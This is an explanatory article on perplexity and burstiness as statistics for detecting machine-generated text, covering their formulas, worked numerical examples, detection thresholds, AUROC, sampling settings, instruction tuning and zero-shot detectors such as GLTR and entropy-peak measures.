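# Perplexity and burstiness as signals of machine-generated text

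## What do perplexity and burstiness measure?

Perplexity and burstiness are two statistics for judging whether a person or a machine wrote a text. Perplexity measures how unpredictable the text is to a language model, the kind of program that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT. Burstiness measures how much perplexity varies within the text, usually from one sentence to the next. Early detectors treated low values of both as signs of a machine. The reasoning was that a program that keeps picking likely words will produce predictable text, with little variation between sentences.

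Perplexity is decades older than its use in detection. Fred Jelinek's speech-recognition group at IBM first applied the term to language models, according to the textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026). Engineers still use it to compare models on the same text, where lower perplexity means better prediction. A detector instead keeps the model fixed and scores the text.

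Both words reached the general public in January 2023 through GPTZero. Edward Tian, a 22-year-old computer science student at Princeton, wrote the program over the winter break, a few weeks after ChatGPT came out, and released it on January 2. His announcement on Twitter drew more than 7 million views, according to The Daily Princetonian's *Edward Tian ’23 creates GPTZero, software to detect plagiarism from AI bot ChatGPT*. Michigan Public's *A college student created an app that can tell whether AI wrote an essay* (2023) reported more than 30,000 users in the first week, enough to crash the app, while Tian's *Perplexity, burstiness, and statistical AI detection* put the figure at half a million.

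### From next-token probabilities to perplexity

A language model processes and generates text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to 1. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the text so far is "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", and a reasonable model gives a fairly high probability to "blue" or "clear" and almost none to "refrigerator".

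The simplest language models estimate the probability of the next word by counting. In a collection of 9,332 questions about restaurants in Berkeley, the word "I" occurs 2,533 times, and "want" immediately follows it 827 times. A model that uses only the previous word therefore gives "want" a probability of 827/2,533, or about 0.33, after "I". Modern models replace the counts with a neural network that uses much more of the earlier text, but they still output a probability for each possible next word.

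A detector scores a text by running it through a language model, called the scoring model, and recording the probability that the model gave to each token based on the tokens before it. If a model generated the text, that model is called the source model. The two are often different because the person running the detector seldom knows which model generated the text.

Each of those probabilities converts into a surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability:

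surprisal of token i = −log₂ p(token i | all earlier tokens)

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is to base 2. A token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, a token with probability 1/8 has 3 bits, and a token with probability 1 has 0 bits. Logarithms also make the calculation more practical, because the surprisals of a text's tokens can be added, whereas their probabilities must be multiplied, and for a text of any real length the product is too small for a computer to handle easily.

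A long text will have a larger total than a short one, so the next step is to divide by the number of tokens, N. The result is log-perplexity, and perplexity undoes the logarithm:

log-perplexity = (surprisal of token 1 + … + surprisal of token N) / N

perplexity = 2^(log-perplexity)

Suppose a scoring model assigns the five tokens in a sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2, 1/8 and 1/2. Their surprisals are 1, 2, 1, 3 and 1 bits, for a total of 8 bits. The log-perplexity is 8/5 = 1.6 bits per token, and the perplexity is 2^1.6, or about 3.0. This equals the fifth root of 256, because the product of the probabilities is 1/256. Many programs use natural logarithms, which give an average of about 1.11 and the same perplexity, e^1.11, or about 3.0.

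A perplexity of 3 means that the text was as hard to predict, on average, as a series of choices among three equally likely tokens. Jurafsky and Martin show this with a toy language of three words, "red", "blue" and "green". If a model gives each word a probability of 1/3, any text in the language has a perplexity of exactly 3. If the model instead gives "red" a probability of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each, the text "red red red red blue" has a perplexity of 1.89, because four of its five words are easy to predict.

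Log-perplexity is also the quantity that language models are trained to minimize. In *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, a paper on a later detector, Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) argue that this makes it reasonable to expect models to score their own output as unsurprising.

Entropy is easy to confuse with surprisal, because both come in bits and both concern the next token. Entropy describes how uncertain the model is before the token appears. It is the average of the surprisals of all the candidates, with each candidate weighted by its own probability:

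entropy = −Σ p(candidate) × log₂ p(candidate)

Surprisal measures how unlikely the actual outcome was, while entropy is the expected surprisal before the outcome is known. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with a horse race taken from an older textbook. Eight horses have chances of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and, for the last four, 1/64 each. The entropy of the race is 2 bits, whichever horse wins. The surprisal is 1 bit if the favourite wins and 6 bits if one of the last four does. Some authors use "entropy" or "cross-entropy" for the average surprisal of a text, which is the same as log-perplexity.

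### Burstiness and its several formulas

An average can hide a good deal. Perplexity sums up how likely the tokens were overall, but it overlooks how unpredictability fluctuates within a text, as *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) points out. Burstiness is an attempt to measure the fluctuation. A common way to compute it is to work out the perplexity of each sentence separately and take the standard deviation of the results, which is roughly the typical distance of a sentence from the document's mean:

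burstiness = √( Σ (perplexity of sentence − mean sentence perplexity)² / number of sentences )

As an example, two documents might each have three sentences of five tokens. In the first, the total surprisals of the sentences are 8, 6 and 8 bits, so their perplexities are about 3.0, 2.3 and 3.0. The burstiness, which is the standard deviation of the unrounded perplexities, is about 0.35. In the second document, the totals are 6, 14 and 8 bits, the perplexities are about 2.3, 7.0 and 3.0, and the burstiness is about 2.05. Most of the difference comes from the second document's unusual middle sentence. Its effect is large partly because perplexity grows exponentially with bits per token. The second document's standard deviation is nearly six times the first's when measured in perplexity, but less than four times when measured in bits per token.

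The two statistics can also vary independently. A document with sentence totals of 8, 8 and 8 bits has the same overall perplexity as one with 6, 10 and 8 bits, about 3.0, because each totals 24 bits over 15 tokens. The first document has a burstiness of zero, and the second has a burstiness of about 0.70.

GPTZero's help page *How do I interpret burstiness or perplexity?* defines burstiness as "how much the perplexity varies over the entire document". To illustrate perplexity, it gives the opening "Hi there, I am an AI", which a model would most likely continue with "assistant"; if the next word were "detector", the perplexity would be much higher. The argument for burstiness was that a person may well write one machine-like sentence by accident but tends to vary construction and word choice over a whole document, while a model applies the same rule at every word. GPTZero set no threshold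 for burstiness and used it as one of several features in its verdict, until the company dropped both signals in autumn 2023.

Burstiness has no standard formula. Tian used the term for variation in "writing patterns" as well as in perplexity. Journalists often described it as variation that readers can see. Michigan Public explained it as a mix of longer or more complex sentences with shorter ones, and Smithsonian magazine described it as varied sentence length. Researchers have also used sentence length: Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, computed burstiness as the standard deviation of a text's sentence lengths divided by their mean. Tarım and Onan (2025), in *Can You Detect the Difference?*, define burstiness as the variance of sentence perplexities but measure the spread of sentence lengths in their experiments.

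These definitions can give very different results. The sentence-length formula, which can be computed without a language model, gives both documents above a burstiness of zero because every sentence in them has five tokens. Their perplexity-based scores are 0.35 and 2.05.

Linguists were already using "burstiness" for a different pattern, the tendency of a particular word to recur in clusters. A novel may go a hundred pages without the word "lighthouse" and then use it eleven times in one chapter. Some of that meaning survives in stylometry, the statistical study of writing style. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) uses "burstiness" for the spread of word frequencies in a text and "entropy" for how evenly those frequencies are distributed. Neither term there refers to a model's predictions. One detector, in *Feature-Augmented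 Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* (2026), computes six burstiness features, including one for sentence length and one for punctuation. Readers can therefore learn very little from a reported burstiness score without its formula.

### Why perplexity has no absolute scale

Perplexity depends on both the text and the model that scores it, because the formula uses the model's probabilities. A plain sentence in a dialect that barely appears in the model's training data can score higher than an intricate one in standard newspaper English. Popular accounts often make perplexity sound like a property of the writing alone. Tian called it "a measurement of randomness" in an interview for Tech & Learning's *What is GPTZero?*, and other outlets called it complexity.

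The effect is large. Jurafsky and Martin scored the same 1.5 million words of the Wall Street Journal with three models that differed only in how many words they processed together. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* gives two scores from GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, for a collection of Wikipedia articles called WikiText-2. *The Geometry of LLM Quantization* (2025) gives scores for the same collection from three of Meta's Llama models. Tarım and Onan scored 500 research paper abstracts with GPT-2. People wrote all of these texts.

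| Human-written text | Scoring model | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal | single-word frequencies only | 962 |
| Wall Street Journal | word pairs | 170 |
| Wall Street Journal | word triples | 109 |
| Research abstracts | GPT-2 | 43.03 (mean) |
| WikiText-2 | GPT-2 large, text in separate blocks | 19.44 |
| WikiText-2 | GPT-2 large, overlapping blocks | 16.44 |
| WikiText-2 | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 11.01 |
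| WikiText-2 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 7.20 |
| WikiText-2 | Llama-2-7B | 5.50 |

Even with one model and one text, the score depends on how it is calculated. GPT-2 can process at most 1,024 tokens at a time. If the program cuts a long text into separate blocks, the tokens at the start of each block have little or no preceding context, and the perplexity is 19.44. If the blocks overlap, most tokens have more context, and the perplexity falls to 16.44. Context also affects burstiness, because a sentence usually looks less predictable when scored alone than when scored after the paragraph leading up to it.

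Perplexity also depends on how a model splits text into tokens. Suppose two models both give the word "lavender" a probability of 1/4,096, which is 12 bits of surprisal. One model treats the word as a single token, so it averages 12 bits per token and its perplexity on the word is 4,096. The other splits the word into three tokens, so it averages 4 bits per token and its perplexity is 16. For this reason, Jurafsky and Martin allow comparisons of perplexity only between models with identical vocabularies, so the last rows of the table are not a valid way to rank the Llama models. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) notes that a fair comparison needs a unit based on the text itself, such as bits per letter or bits per byte. Both models give "lavender" 1.5 bits per letter.

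The best-known perplexity threshold comes from GPTZero, which told its users that there "isn't an absolute scale for perplexity", and then that a perplexity above 85 is more likely than not to come from a human source. Tian's article repeats the rule. Neither page names the scoring model, and the threshold can't be interpreted without it. With GPT-2, the human-written Wikipedia collection scores far below 85, and so do nearly all of the research abstracts. With the word-triple model, the Wall Street Journal scores 109 and would pass as human, but only because that model predicts text poorly.

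### Thresholds, error rates and AUROC

A detector can classify a text by its perplexity only after someone picks a threshold, the score at which the label switches from "human" to "machine". A zero-shot detector uses a language model's probabilities without training on labelled examples, though its makers may still use such examples to set the threshold. A trained classifier learns from many texts labelled human or machine, and its score also needs a threshold.

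At a given threshold, a detector's true positive rate is the share of machine texts it flags as machine-generated, and its false positive rate is the share of human texts it flags. Suppose four human texts have perplexities of 12, 25, 38 and 60 under some scoring model, and four machine texts have perplexities of 8, 11, 16 and 30. A detector that flags everything below 20 flags three of the four machine texts and one of the four human texts, so its true positive rate is 75% and its false positive rate is 25%. Lowering the threshold to 12 reduces the false positive rate to zero, but also reduces the true positive rate to 50%. Raising it to 35 increases the true positive rate to 100% and the false positive rate to 50%.

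Researchers often want a single figure that does not depend on the threshold, and they usually use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (some papers write AUC). It equals the chance that the detector ranks a randomly chosen machine text as more machine-like than a randomly chosen human one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The eight texts form 16 pairs of one machine text and one human text. The machine text has the lower perplexity in 13 of them, so the AUROC is 13/16, or about 0.81.

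A detector can have a good AUROC and still be unsafe to use. Suppose a second detector ranks the eight texts like this, from most to least machine-like: machine, human, machine, machine, machine, human, human, human. Its AUROC is also 13/16, but it can catch only one machine text before it flags a human one, while the first detector could catch two. Hans and colleagues argue that false accusations are the most worrying harm of machine-text detection, and they report the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.01%, or one human text in 10,000. They also found that when the false positive rate is below 1%, AUROC often has no correlation with the share of machine texts that a detector catches. Even a 1% rate means 100 false accusations for every 10,000 essays that students wrote themselves.

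## Is machine text really more predictable and more even than human text?

A perplexity detector can work only if language models predict machine text better than they predict human text, and a burstiness detector can work only if human text varies more than machine text. Text from today's chatbots is more predictable on average, but nothing about language models guarantees this, and changing their settings can reverse it. Human text varies more by some measures but not by others.

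### Where the predictability gap comes from

The simplest case is one in which the source model is also the scoring model. Let p stand for the probabilities with which people choose the next word in some context, and q for the probabilities that the model gives to the same words. Nobody can observe p in full, but it makes the reasoning exact. When the model scores human text, the result on average is

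surprisal of human text = −Σ p(word) × log₂ q(word) = entropy of p + divergence of q from p

The entropy of p is the uncertainty in human writing, which would remain even if the model were perfect. The divergence, Σ p(word) × log₂ [p(word) / q(word)], is the extra surprisal from the model's errors. It is never negative and is zero only when q equals p.

Now suppose the model generates the text, drawing each word at random according to q. Each word turns up exactly as often as q implies, so there is no error to add:

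surprisal of the model's own text = entropy of q

In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) found that as outputs from Llama-3-8B-Instruct grew longer, the difference between their log-perplexity and the model's average entropy shrank towards zero.

Subtracting one from the other gives the gap that a perplexity detector relies on:

gap = entropy of p + divergence of q from p − entropy of q

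For a perfect model, q equals p, so the divergence is zero, the two entropies cancel, and there is no gap. The gap can also be negative, because a model that spreads its probability too widely has higher entropy than human writing.

Training minimizes a model's log-perplexity on human text by reducing the divergence between the model's distribution and that of human text. On its own, this narrows the gap in log-perplexity between human and machine text, which weakens a common argument for perplexity detection. Hans and colleagues reasoned that models should score their own output as unsurprising because training minimizes log-perplexity, and *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* presents a similar argument as a formal inequality.

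The Walden Pond example from earlier shows the different cases. Suppose that after "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", people write "blue" half the time, "clear" a quarter of the time and "still" a quarter of the time. The entropy of p is then 1.5 bits. The table gives the average surprisal of the next word, in bits, for several imaginary models.

| Model and how it picks words | Human text | Model's text | Gap |
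|---|---|---|---|
| Same probabilities as people | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| "Still" 1/2, "blue" and "clear" 1/4 each | 1.75 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| "Blue" 1/4, "clear" and "still" 1/8 each, and the other 1/2 spread over 64 unsuitable words | 2.5 | 4.75 | −2.25 |
| The same model, limited to its three likeliest words | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| The same model, always picking its likeliest word | 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 |

The last three rows are for the same model with the same set of probabilities. Changing only the rule for picking words moves the gap from strongly negative to positive.

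A detector usually has to score text with a different model from the one that generated it. The two models assign different probabilities, which adds a divergence term to the expected log-perplexity of machine text. The detector also doesn't have the request that the source model was responding to, so a word that was almost certain given the request may be improbable without it. Both effects can narrow the perplexity gap between machine and human text.

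### How temperature and truncation widen the gap

Programs that generate text seldom draw words from the model's unadjusted probabilities. One common adjustment, called temperature, divides the model's raw scores by a number t before converting them to probabilities. This is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/t and rescaling the results to add up to 1. With t = 0.5, the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 become 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The average surprisal of the chosen word, measured with the original probabilities, then falls from 1.5 bits to 1.33.

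Another adjustment, truncation, removes unlikely tokens from the draw. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens, such as 40. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced a more flexible version, nucleus sampling, which keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen share. If the share is 0.9 and the candidates have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.06 and 0.04, it keeps the first three and rescales them to about 0.56, 0.33 and 0.11. The set shrinks when one token dominates and grows when many are plausible.

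Holtzman and colleagues measured what these choices do to perplexity. They had GPT-2 Large continue the openings of web pages for up to 200 tokens, producing 5,000 passages with each method. They then used the same model to score the passages and the human originals.

| How the text was produced | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Likeliest token every time | 1.50 |
| 40 likeliest tokens, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 |
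| 40 likeliest tokens | 6.88 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.25 |
| People | 12.38 |
| Nucleus sampling, share 0.95 | 13.13 |
| 640 likeliest tokens | 13.82 |
| No restriction | 22.73 |

When GPT-2 sampled tokens without restriction, its text was much less predictable than human text. Holtzman and colleagues attributed this to the "unreliable tail", tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together receive too much probability. One odd choice also makes the context stranger for everything after it. An unrestricted passage about stranded whales soon mentioned a migration of "umidauda", a word that GPT-2 had made up. When GPT-2 always chose the most likely token, about 74% of passages ended in a repeating loop. Nucleus sampling produced readable text that was slightly less predictable than human writing, so a perplexity threshold would have been little use for detecting it.

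The paper also suggests why people don't write the most probable text. According to the philosopher Paul Grice, speakers avoid stating the obvious, and a text made up of the most predictable words would mostly state the obvious. This explanation is a conjecture, but Holtzman and colleagues did observe that human text rarely stays highly probable for several tokens in a row.

The best-known early detection tool, *GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019), was designed for restricted sampling. It relies on systems generating text mostly from words to which they assign high probability. It colours each word by its rank among the scoring model's predictions, with green for the top 10, yellow for the top 100, red for the top 1,000 and purple for the rest. It also shows each word's probability and the entropy of the model's predictions for that position. In a test, 35 students told real from generated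 text with 54% accuracy without the colours and 72% with them.

Gehrmann and colleagues tested the statistics on 50 articles from each of three human and three machine sources. The human texts used words outside GPT-2's top 100 predictions 2.41 times as often as the machine texts did. A classifier based on the four colour groups reached an AUROC of 0.87, while one based on the words' average probability reached 0.71, and its score varied greatly with the sources tested. Two of the machine sources were GPT-2 itself, one at temperature 0.7 and the other limited to its 40 most likely tokens. In Holtzman and colleagues' measurements, the 40-token limit alone roughly halves perplexity relative to human text. The results therefore apply to GPT-2 with settings that make its text easier to detect. Gehrmann and colleagues note that a 2008 study found the opposite pattern for entropy, which they attribute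 to the much weaker language models of the time.

### What instruction tuning adds

A base model is trained only to predict text, mostly written by people. An instruction-tuned model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is trained further to follow requests and give answers that people prefer, rather than to match human writing. This further training tends to concentrate probability on fewer words, which lowers the entropy of q even without lowering the temperature or truncating the distribution.

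Yang and colleagues measured how tuning changed Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. They converted average entropy into a "branching factor", the entropy version of perplexity, which gives the effective number of next tokens available at each step. Tuning reduced the branching factor by a factor of two to five overall, or 1 to 2.3 bits of entropy per token. The drop could be much larger at the start of an answer, such as from 12 to 1.2. Yang and colleagues suggest that temperature and truncation matter less for chatbots because tuning leaves so few plausible tokens for these settings to remove.

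They also gave base models a short chatbot-style opening, such as "Sure". The branching factor dropped quickly, as it had after tuning. This suggests that tuning steers a model towards predictable continuations that the base model could already produce.

The effect appears even when every answer should be equally likely. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) examined how models choose a number, with 30 to pick from in one version of the task. Instruction tuning lowered the entropy of the answers in every pair of base and tuned models. Some tuned models gave the same number every time, though that number differed between models.

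Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, came close to directly testing the derivation, using human stories from *The New Yorker* and writing workshops. For each sentence in a story, a model received all the preceding text, wrote its own next sentence with the same number of tokens, and then scored both sentences. Sui turned off temperature and nucleus sampling so that the output would reflect the model's actual probabilities. Across 28 models, the typical human sentence had about two to four times the surprisal of the model's own.

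Tuning usually widened the difference. For Gemma-3-4B, the ratio rose from 2.21 to 3.90 after tuning. But on the *New Yorker* stories, it hardly changed for Llama-3.1-8B (2.17 to 2.13) or Mistral-Small-24B (2.12 to 2.07). Tuning also had less effect on larger models in the OLMo-2 family, raising the ratio by 38% at 7 billion parameters and by only 8% at 32 billion.

The base-model figures are harder to explain because all of them were above 2, while text from unrestricted GPT-2 was less predictable than human writing. The choice of human texts may explain part of the difference. Holtzman and colleagues used web pages from the same collection as GPT-2's training data, so the model probably diverged little from them, whereas literary fiction is further from what most models have learned. Newer models probably also assign less probability to unsuitable words. The measurement may contribute too,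 since Sui's software gave exact probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens and the surprisal of rarer human choices had to be estimated. The ratio of 2 for base models is therefore less certain than the finding that tuning tends to raise it.

### How large is the gap for current models?

A detector has to find the gap between human and machine text without knowing the source model or the prompt. In October 2026, Wang, Rushing and colleagues tested this in *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection*, using five instruction-tuned models and seven collections of human text, including news, stories and answers to questions. They asked each model to continue the start of a human text or answer the same question, usually in about 150 words. They trimmed each human text and its machine counterpart to the same length, then scored both with Qwen3.5-2B, which is far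 smaller than most of the models that generated the text.

Likelihood alone, which ranks texts in the same order as perplexity, had an average AUROC of 0.77, so the human text was more predictable in about 23% of human–machine pairs. Entropy alone, which ignores which word actually comes next, did slightly better, at 0.81. Machine text tends to have contexts in which few next words are likely.

These averages depend on both the model that wrote the text and the model that scored it. The AUROC for likelihood ranged from 0.69 on text from OLMo-3-7B to 0.85 on text from Mistral Small 4. On text from OLMo-3.1-32B, changing the scoring model from Qwen3.5-2B to Falcon-7B, a 2023 model, reduced the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.53 for likelihood and from 0.84 to 0.41 for entropy. With Falcon, likelihood was close to guessing and entropy was slightly worse than guessing.

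Wang and colleagues also scored text with the model that wrote it, which was possible for four of the five source models. For those four, the average AUROC for likelihood rose from 0.75 to 0.84, as the derivation would suggest, because the scoring model no longer diverged from the source model. The detector still lacked the original request. The average AUROC for entropy alone fell from 0.80 to 0.74.

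The gap is smaller when a model rewrites human text. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of personal narratives before and after rewriting. Rewriting lowered perplexity from 22.8 to an average of 17.7 with GPT-5.4, 20.7 with Claude Sonnet and 21.8 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. A difference of one point, as with Gemini, is of little use for judging a single document.

Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, paired 496 human articles with machine rewrites and found that the words in the rewrites were more predictable in context. The rewrites also used longer and rarer words and a more varied vocabulary. Both findings can hold because perplexity measures how well each word fits its context, and even a rare word can be easy to predict in the right place.

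File compression also provides some evidence, and it doesn't depend on a scoring model. Compression programs shorten a text by exploiting its repeated patterns, so a more regular text compresses to a smaller share of its original size. *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (2026) found that machine text compressed further than human text on average. Longer machine texts also compressed further than shorter ones, a trend that human texts did not show. Compression reflects repetition more than meaning or context, so it confirms only part of what perplexity measures.

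### The evidence that human writing is burstier

The case for burstiness began mostly as an intuition about how people write. *Why Perplexity and Burstiness Fail to Detect AI* (Emi, 2025) illustrates this intuition with restaurant reviews scored by GPT-2. The machine reviews were predictable throughout, while the human ones were mostly predictable with occasional spikes in perplexity. Emi, who works for Pangram, a company that sells a detector based on a different method, accepts the pattern but argues that it is too unreliable to use.

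In *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection*, Basani and Chen used GPT-2 to score every token in 200 human essays and 200 GPT-4-Turbo essays on comparable topics, then calculated the mean and variance of surprisal within each essay. Both tended to be higher in the human essays, which also differed more from one another.

The DivEye detector turns the sequence of surprisals into nine features. Four describe the overall distribution: its mean, variance, lopsidedness and how often extreme values occur. Two more describe the change from each token to the next, and the last three describe how that change changes. If three tokens have surprisals of 2, 5 and 1 bits, the changes are +3 and −4, and the change between those is −7. A trained classifier combines the nine features. On a benchmark that mixes many topics and source models, the four distribution features had an AUROC of 0.82, and adding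 the other five raised it to 0.88. The order of surprising and predictable words therefore carries some information that the average and variance don't capture.

*GPT-who* (Venkatraman, Uchendu and Lee, 2023) reached a similar result earlier, on more texts. It scored four large benchmark collections with GPT-2 XL and calculated both the variance of surprisal and the average difference in surprisal between neighbouring tokens. The two measures can give different results. For example, the sequences 1, 5, 1, 5 and 1, 1, 5, 5 have the same variance, but the first changes by 4 bits at every step and the second changes only once. Human text was generally less even than machine text, though not for every source model.

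Neither variance formula adjusts for average surprisal, which tends to be higher in human text. If every surprisal in a text doubles, so that 1, 2, 3 becomes 2, 4, 6, the variance quadruples although the pattern is the same. The usual burstiness formula is even more sensitive to the average because it uses perplexity. Two sentences with log-perplexities of 1 and 2 bits have perplexities of 2 and 4, and a burstiness of 1. Two sentences at 3 and 4 bits also differ by one bit, but they have perplexities of 8 and 16, and a burstiness of 4. Some of the extra burstiness in human writing may therefore come from its higher average surprisal, which perplexity already measures.

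### Do people spread information evenly?

A hypothesis from psycholinguistics appears to contradict the claim that people write in bursts. According to the uniform information density hypothesis, language users prefer to spread information evenly through an utterance, with information measured as surprisal. Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis*, give one way to derive it. Suppose that very surprising words take disproportionately more effort to process:

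effort = Σ (surprisal of word)ᵏ + c × number of words, where k is greater than 1 and c is a positive constant

With k = 2 and a message of 8 bits in four words, the first term is 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16 if each word carries 2 bits, and 25 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 28 if one word carries 5 bits and the others 1 each. The even version therefore takes less effort. Meister and colleagues found that native speakers rated sentences with less even surprisal as less acceptable. Their reading-time data were compatible with the hypothesis, but also with a simpler theory in which effort rises in proportion to surprisal.

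As *Revisiting Entropy Rate Constancy in Text* (2023) states the hypothesis, speakers who can choose between two otherwise identical utterances tend to choose the one that distributes information more evenly. *Signal Smoothing and Syntactic Choices* quotes a version that applies only "within the bounds defined by" grammar. For example, an English speaker can say "She knew that the train was late" or leave out "that", and the hypothesis concerns only which of the two the speaker will prefer. It doesn't predict whether a person's essay will be more even than a chatbot's, because a writer could choose the more even option every time and still produce a less even text than a machine would.

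Human writing is also uneven in some respects. *Is Information Density Uniform when Utterances are Grounded on Perception and Discourse?* (2026) found that surprisal jumps at the start of sentences and paragraphs in languages including English, German and Bengali. Meister and colleagues note that prose writers often put a short, informative sentence among longer ones to avoid monotony, and that this may make the text easier to read.

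Detection researchers have nevertheless used the hypothesis to support opposite predictions, so the question has to be settled by measurement. Basani and Chen argue that language models follow the hypothesis too strictly, so human writing should be burstier. Wang and colleagues argue that people follow it and models do not, so machine text should fluctuate more sharply. Venkatraman and colleagues started from the principle that people spread information evenly, but found human text less even than most machine text.

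### A measure of peaks in entropy

Wang and colleagues expected generated text to alternate between predictable stretches and "forking tokens", places where the text could continue in several directions. These often occur at words such as "however" or "thus". Entropy should rise sharply at such points and then fall again. They measured this as follows:

1. Run the text through a scoring model and record the entropy before each token.
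2. Find every peak, meaning a value higher than the ones immediately before and after it.
3. From each peak, go left until reaching a higher value or the start of the text, and note the lowest value on the way. Do the same to the right, stopping at a higher value or the end.
4. Subtract the higher of these two low points from the height of the peak. The result is the peak's prominence, a term also used for mountains.
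5. Add up the prominences and divide by the number of tokens. This is the peak prominence rate.
6. Divide that by the text's mean entropy to get the relative peak prominence rate, or RelPPR. A higher value counts as evidence of a machine.

Suppose a machine text of eight tokens has entropies of 1, 3, 2, 5, 1, 2, 1 and 1 bits. The peaks are 3, 5 and the second 2. The lowest value is 1 to the left of the 3 and 2 between the 3 and the higher 5. Prominence is measured from the higher of these two lows, so the 3 has a prominence of 3 − 2 = 1. The 5 has a low of 1 on each side, so its prominence is 5 − 1 = 4. The last peak has a prominence of 2 − 1 = 1. The prominences add up to 6. Dividing by the eight tokens gives a peak prominence rate of 0.75, and dividing that by the mean entropy of 2 bits gives a RelPPR of 0.375.

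A human text might have entropies of 3, 6, 5, 8, 4, 6, 4 and 4. Its three peaks would have prominences of 1, 4 and 2.

| | Mean entropy | Total prominence | Peak prominence rate | RelPPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine text | 2 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Human text | 5 | 7 | 0.875 | 0.175 |

The human text fluctuates more in absolute terms, but the machine text fluctuates more relative to its level of entropy. Without adjusting for that level, the measure would rank the two texts in the wrong order.

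In the October 2026 study, RelPPR had an average AUROC of 0.87, higher than every other detector tested, including those that compare two models. The peak prominence rate without normalization had only 0.60, so machine text fluctuated more, but mostly relative to its own low average. Much of the result comes from dividing by that average. Mean entropy alone has an AUROC of 0.81, and dividing by a smaller number raises the score of machine text even if its peaks are no larger. Adding the peaks raises the AUROC from 0.81 to 0.87.

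The results also changed when the source models scored their own text. The AUROC of the unnormalized rate fell to 0.40, meaning human text had the larger fluctuations in about 60% of pairs. RelPPR reached 0.73, slightly below the 0.74 of mean entropy alone, so the peaks no longer helped. Whether machine text has larger peaks in absolute terms therefore depends on which model scores the text.

### Do the findings conflict?

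Human writing can be both "bursty" and "smooth", because the studies measured different things. Detectors usually define burstiness by comparing whole sentences, whereas DivEye and RelPPR follow the text from token to token. Suppose a text has two sentences whose tokens have surprisals of 1, 5, 1, 5 and 5, 1, 5, 1 bits. Each sentence averages 3 bits, so both have a perplexity of 8 and the burstiness is zero, even though surprisal changes at almost every token. If the surprisals are instead 2, 2, 2, 2 and 4, 4, 4, 4, they change only once, but the sentence perplexities are 4 and 16 and the burstiness is 6.

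DivEye and RelPPR also differ in that DivEye tracks surprisal and RelPPR tracks entropy. Surprisal depends on the word the writer chose, while entropy depends only on the context before it. If the scoring model gives nearly all the probability to one word and the writer uses another, surprisal is high even though entropy is low. Gehrmann and colleagues found that the New York Times articles they tested used improbable words more often than GPT-2's text did, even where entropy was low. Human writing could therefore have sharper peaks in surprisal while machine writing has sharper peaks in entropy relative to its mean.

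The results are compatible, but nobody yet knows how much of each result comes from the writing and how much from the measurement. Basani and Chen's essay comparison used GPT-4-Turbo as the source model and GPT-2 as the scoring model. Wang and colleagues used newer source models, a different scoring model and different texts, and divided by the mean.

A fair test would apply every measure to the same pairs of human and machine texts, matched for topic and length. Researchers would record both surprisal and entropy for every token. They would then calculate how much each varies between tokens and between sentences, with and without dividing by the mean, and report an AUROC for all eight combinations. The texts would have to be longer than the about 200 tokens that Wang and colleagues used, because a standard deviation based on a handful of sentences is unreliable. The researchers would also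 need several scoring models, including the source model where possible.

The most informative comparison would use human and machine texts with the same log-perplexity. Burstiness would add information beyond perplexity only if the human texts still varied more from sentence to sentence.

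## How do zero-shot detectors turn predictability into a verdict?

A perplexity score reflects both how predictable the writer's choices were and how much the subject and context limited those choices. A list of ingredients, for example, is easier to predict than a poem, whoever writes it. Most work on zero-shot detectors since 2019 has tried to separate these two effects, usually by estimating how surprising a machine's version of the same passage would have been.

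### Thresholds on likelihood and rank

The simplest zero-shot detector computes a text's average log-likelihood, the mean of the log-probabilities that the scoring model gave to its tokens, and flags any text above a threshold. Average log-likelihood is log-perplexity with the sign reversed, so this is equivalent to flagging text whose perplexity is below a threshold. A sentence with a log-perplexity of 1.6 bits has an average log-likelihood of −1.6, and a detector with a threshold of −2 would flag it. The calculation takes a single run of the scoring model.

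A similar method uses each token's rank among the scoring model's predictions. Averaging the raw ranks gives far too much weight to the occasional rare token, so most detectors take the logarithm of each rank first. Suppose one text has ranks of 1, 2, 1 and 1,024, and another has 32, 64, 32 and 64. The first text's average rank is 257 and the second's is 48, because a single unusual token raises the first average. With base-2 logarithms, the first text averages 2.75 and the second 5.5, so the first looks more machine-like, which fits the low ranks of its other three tokens.

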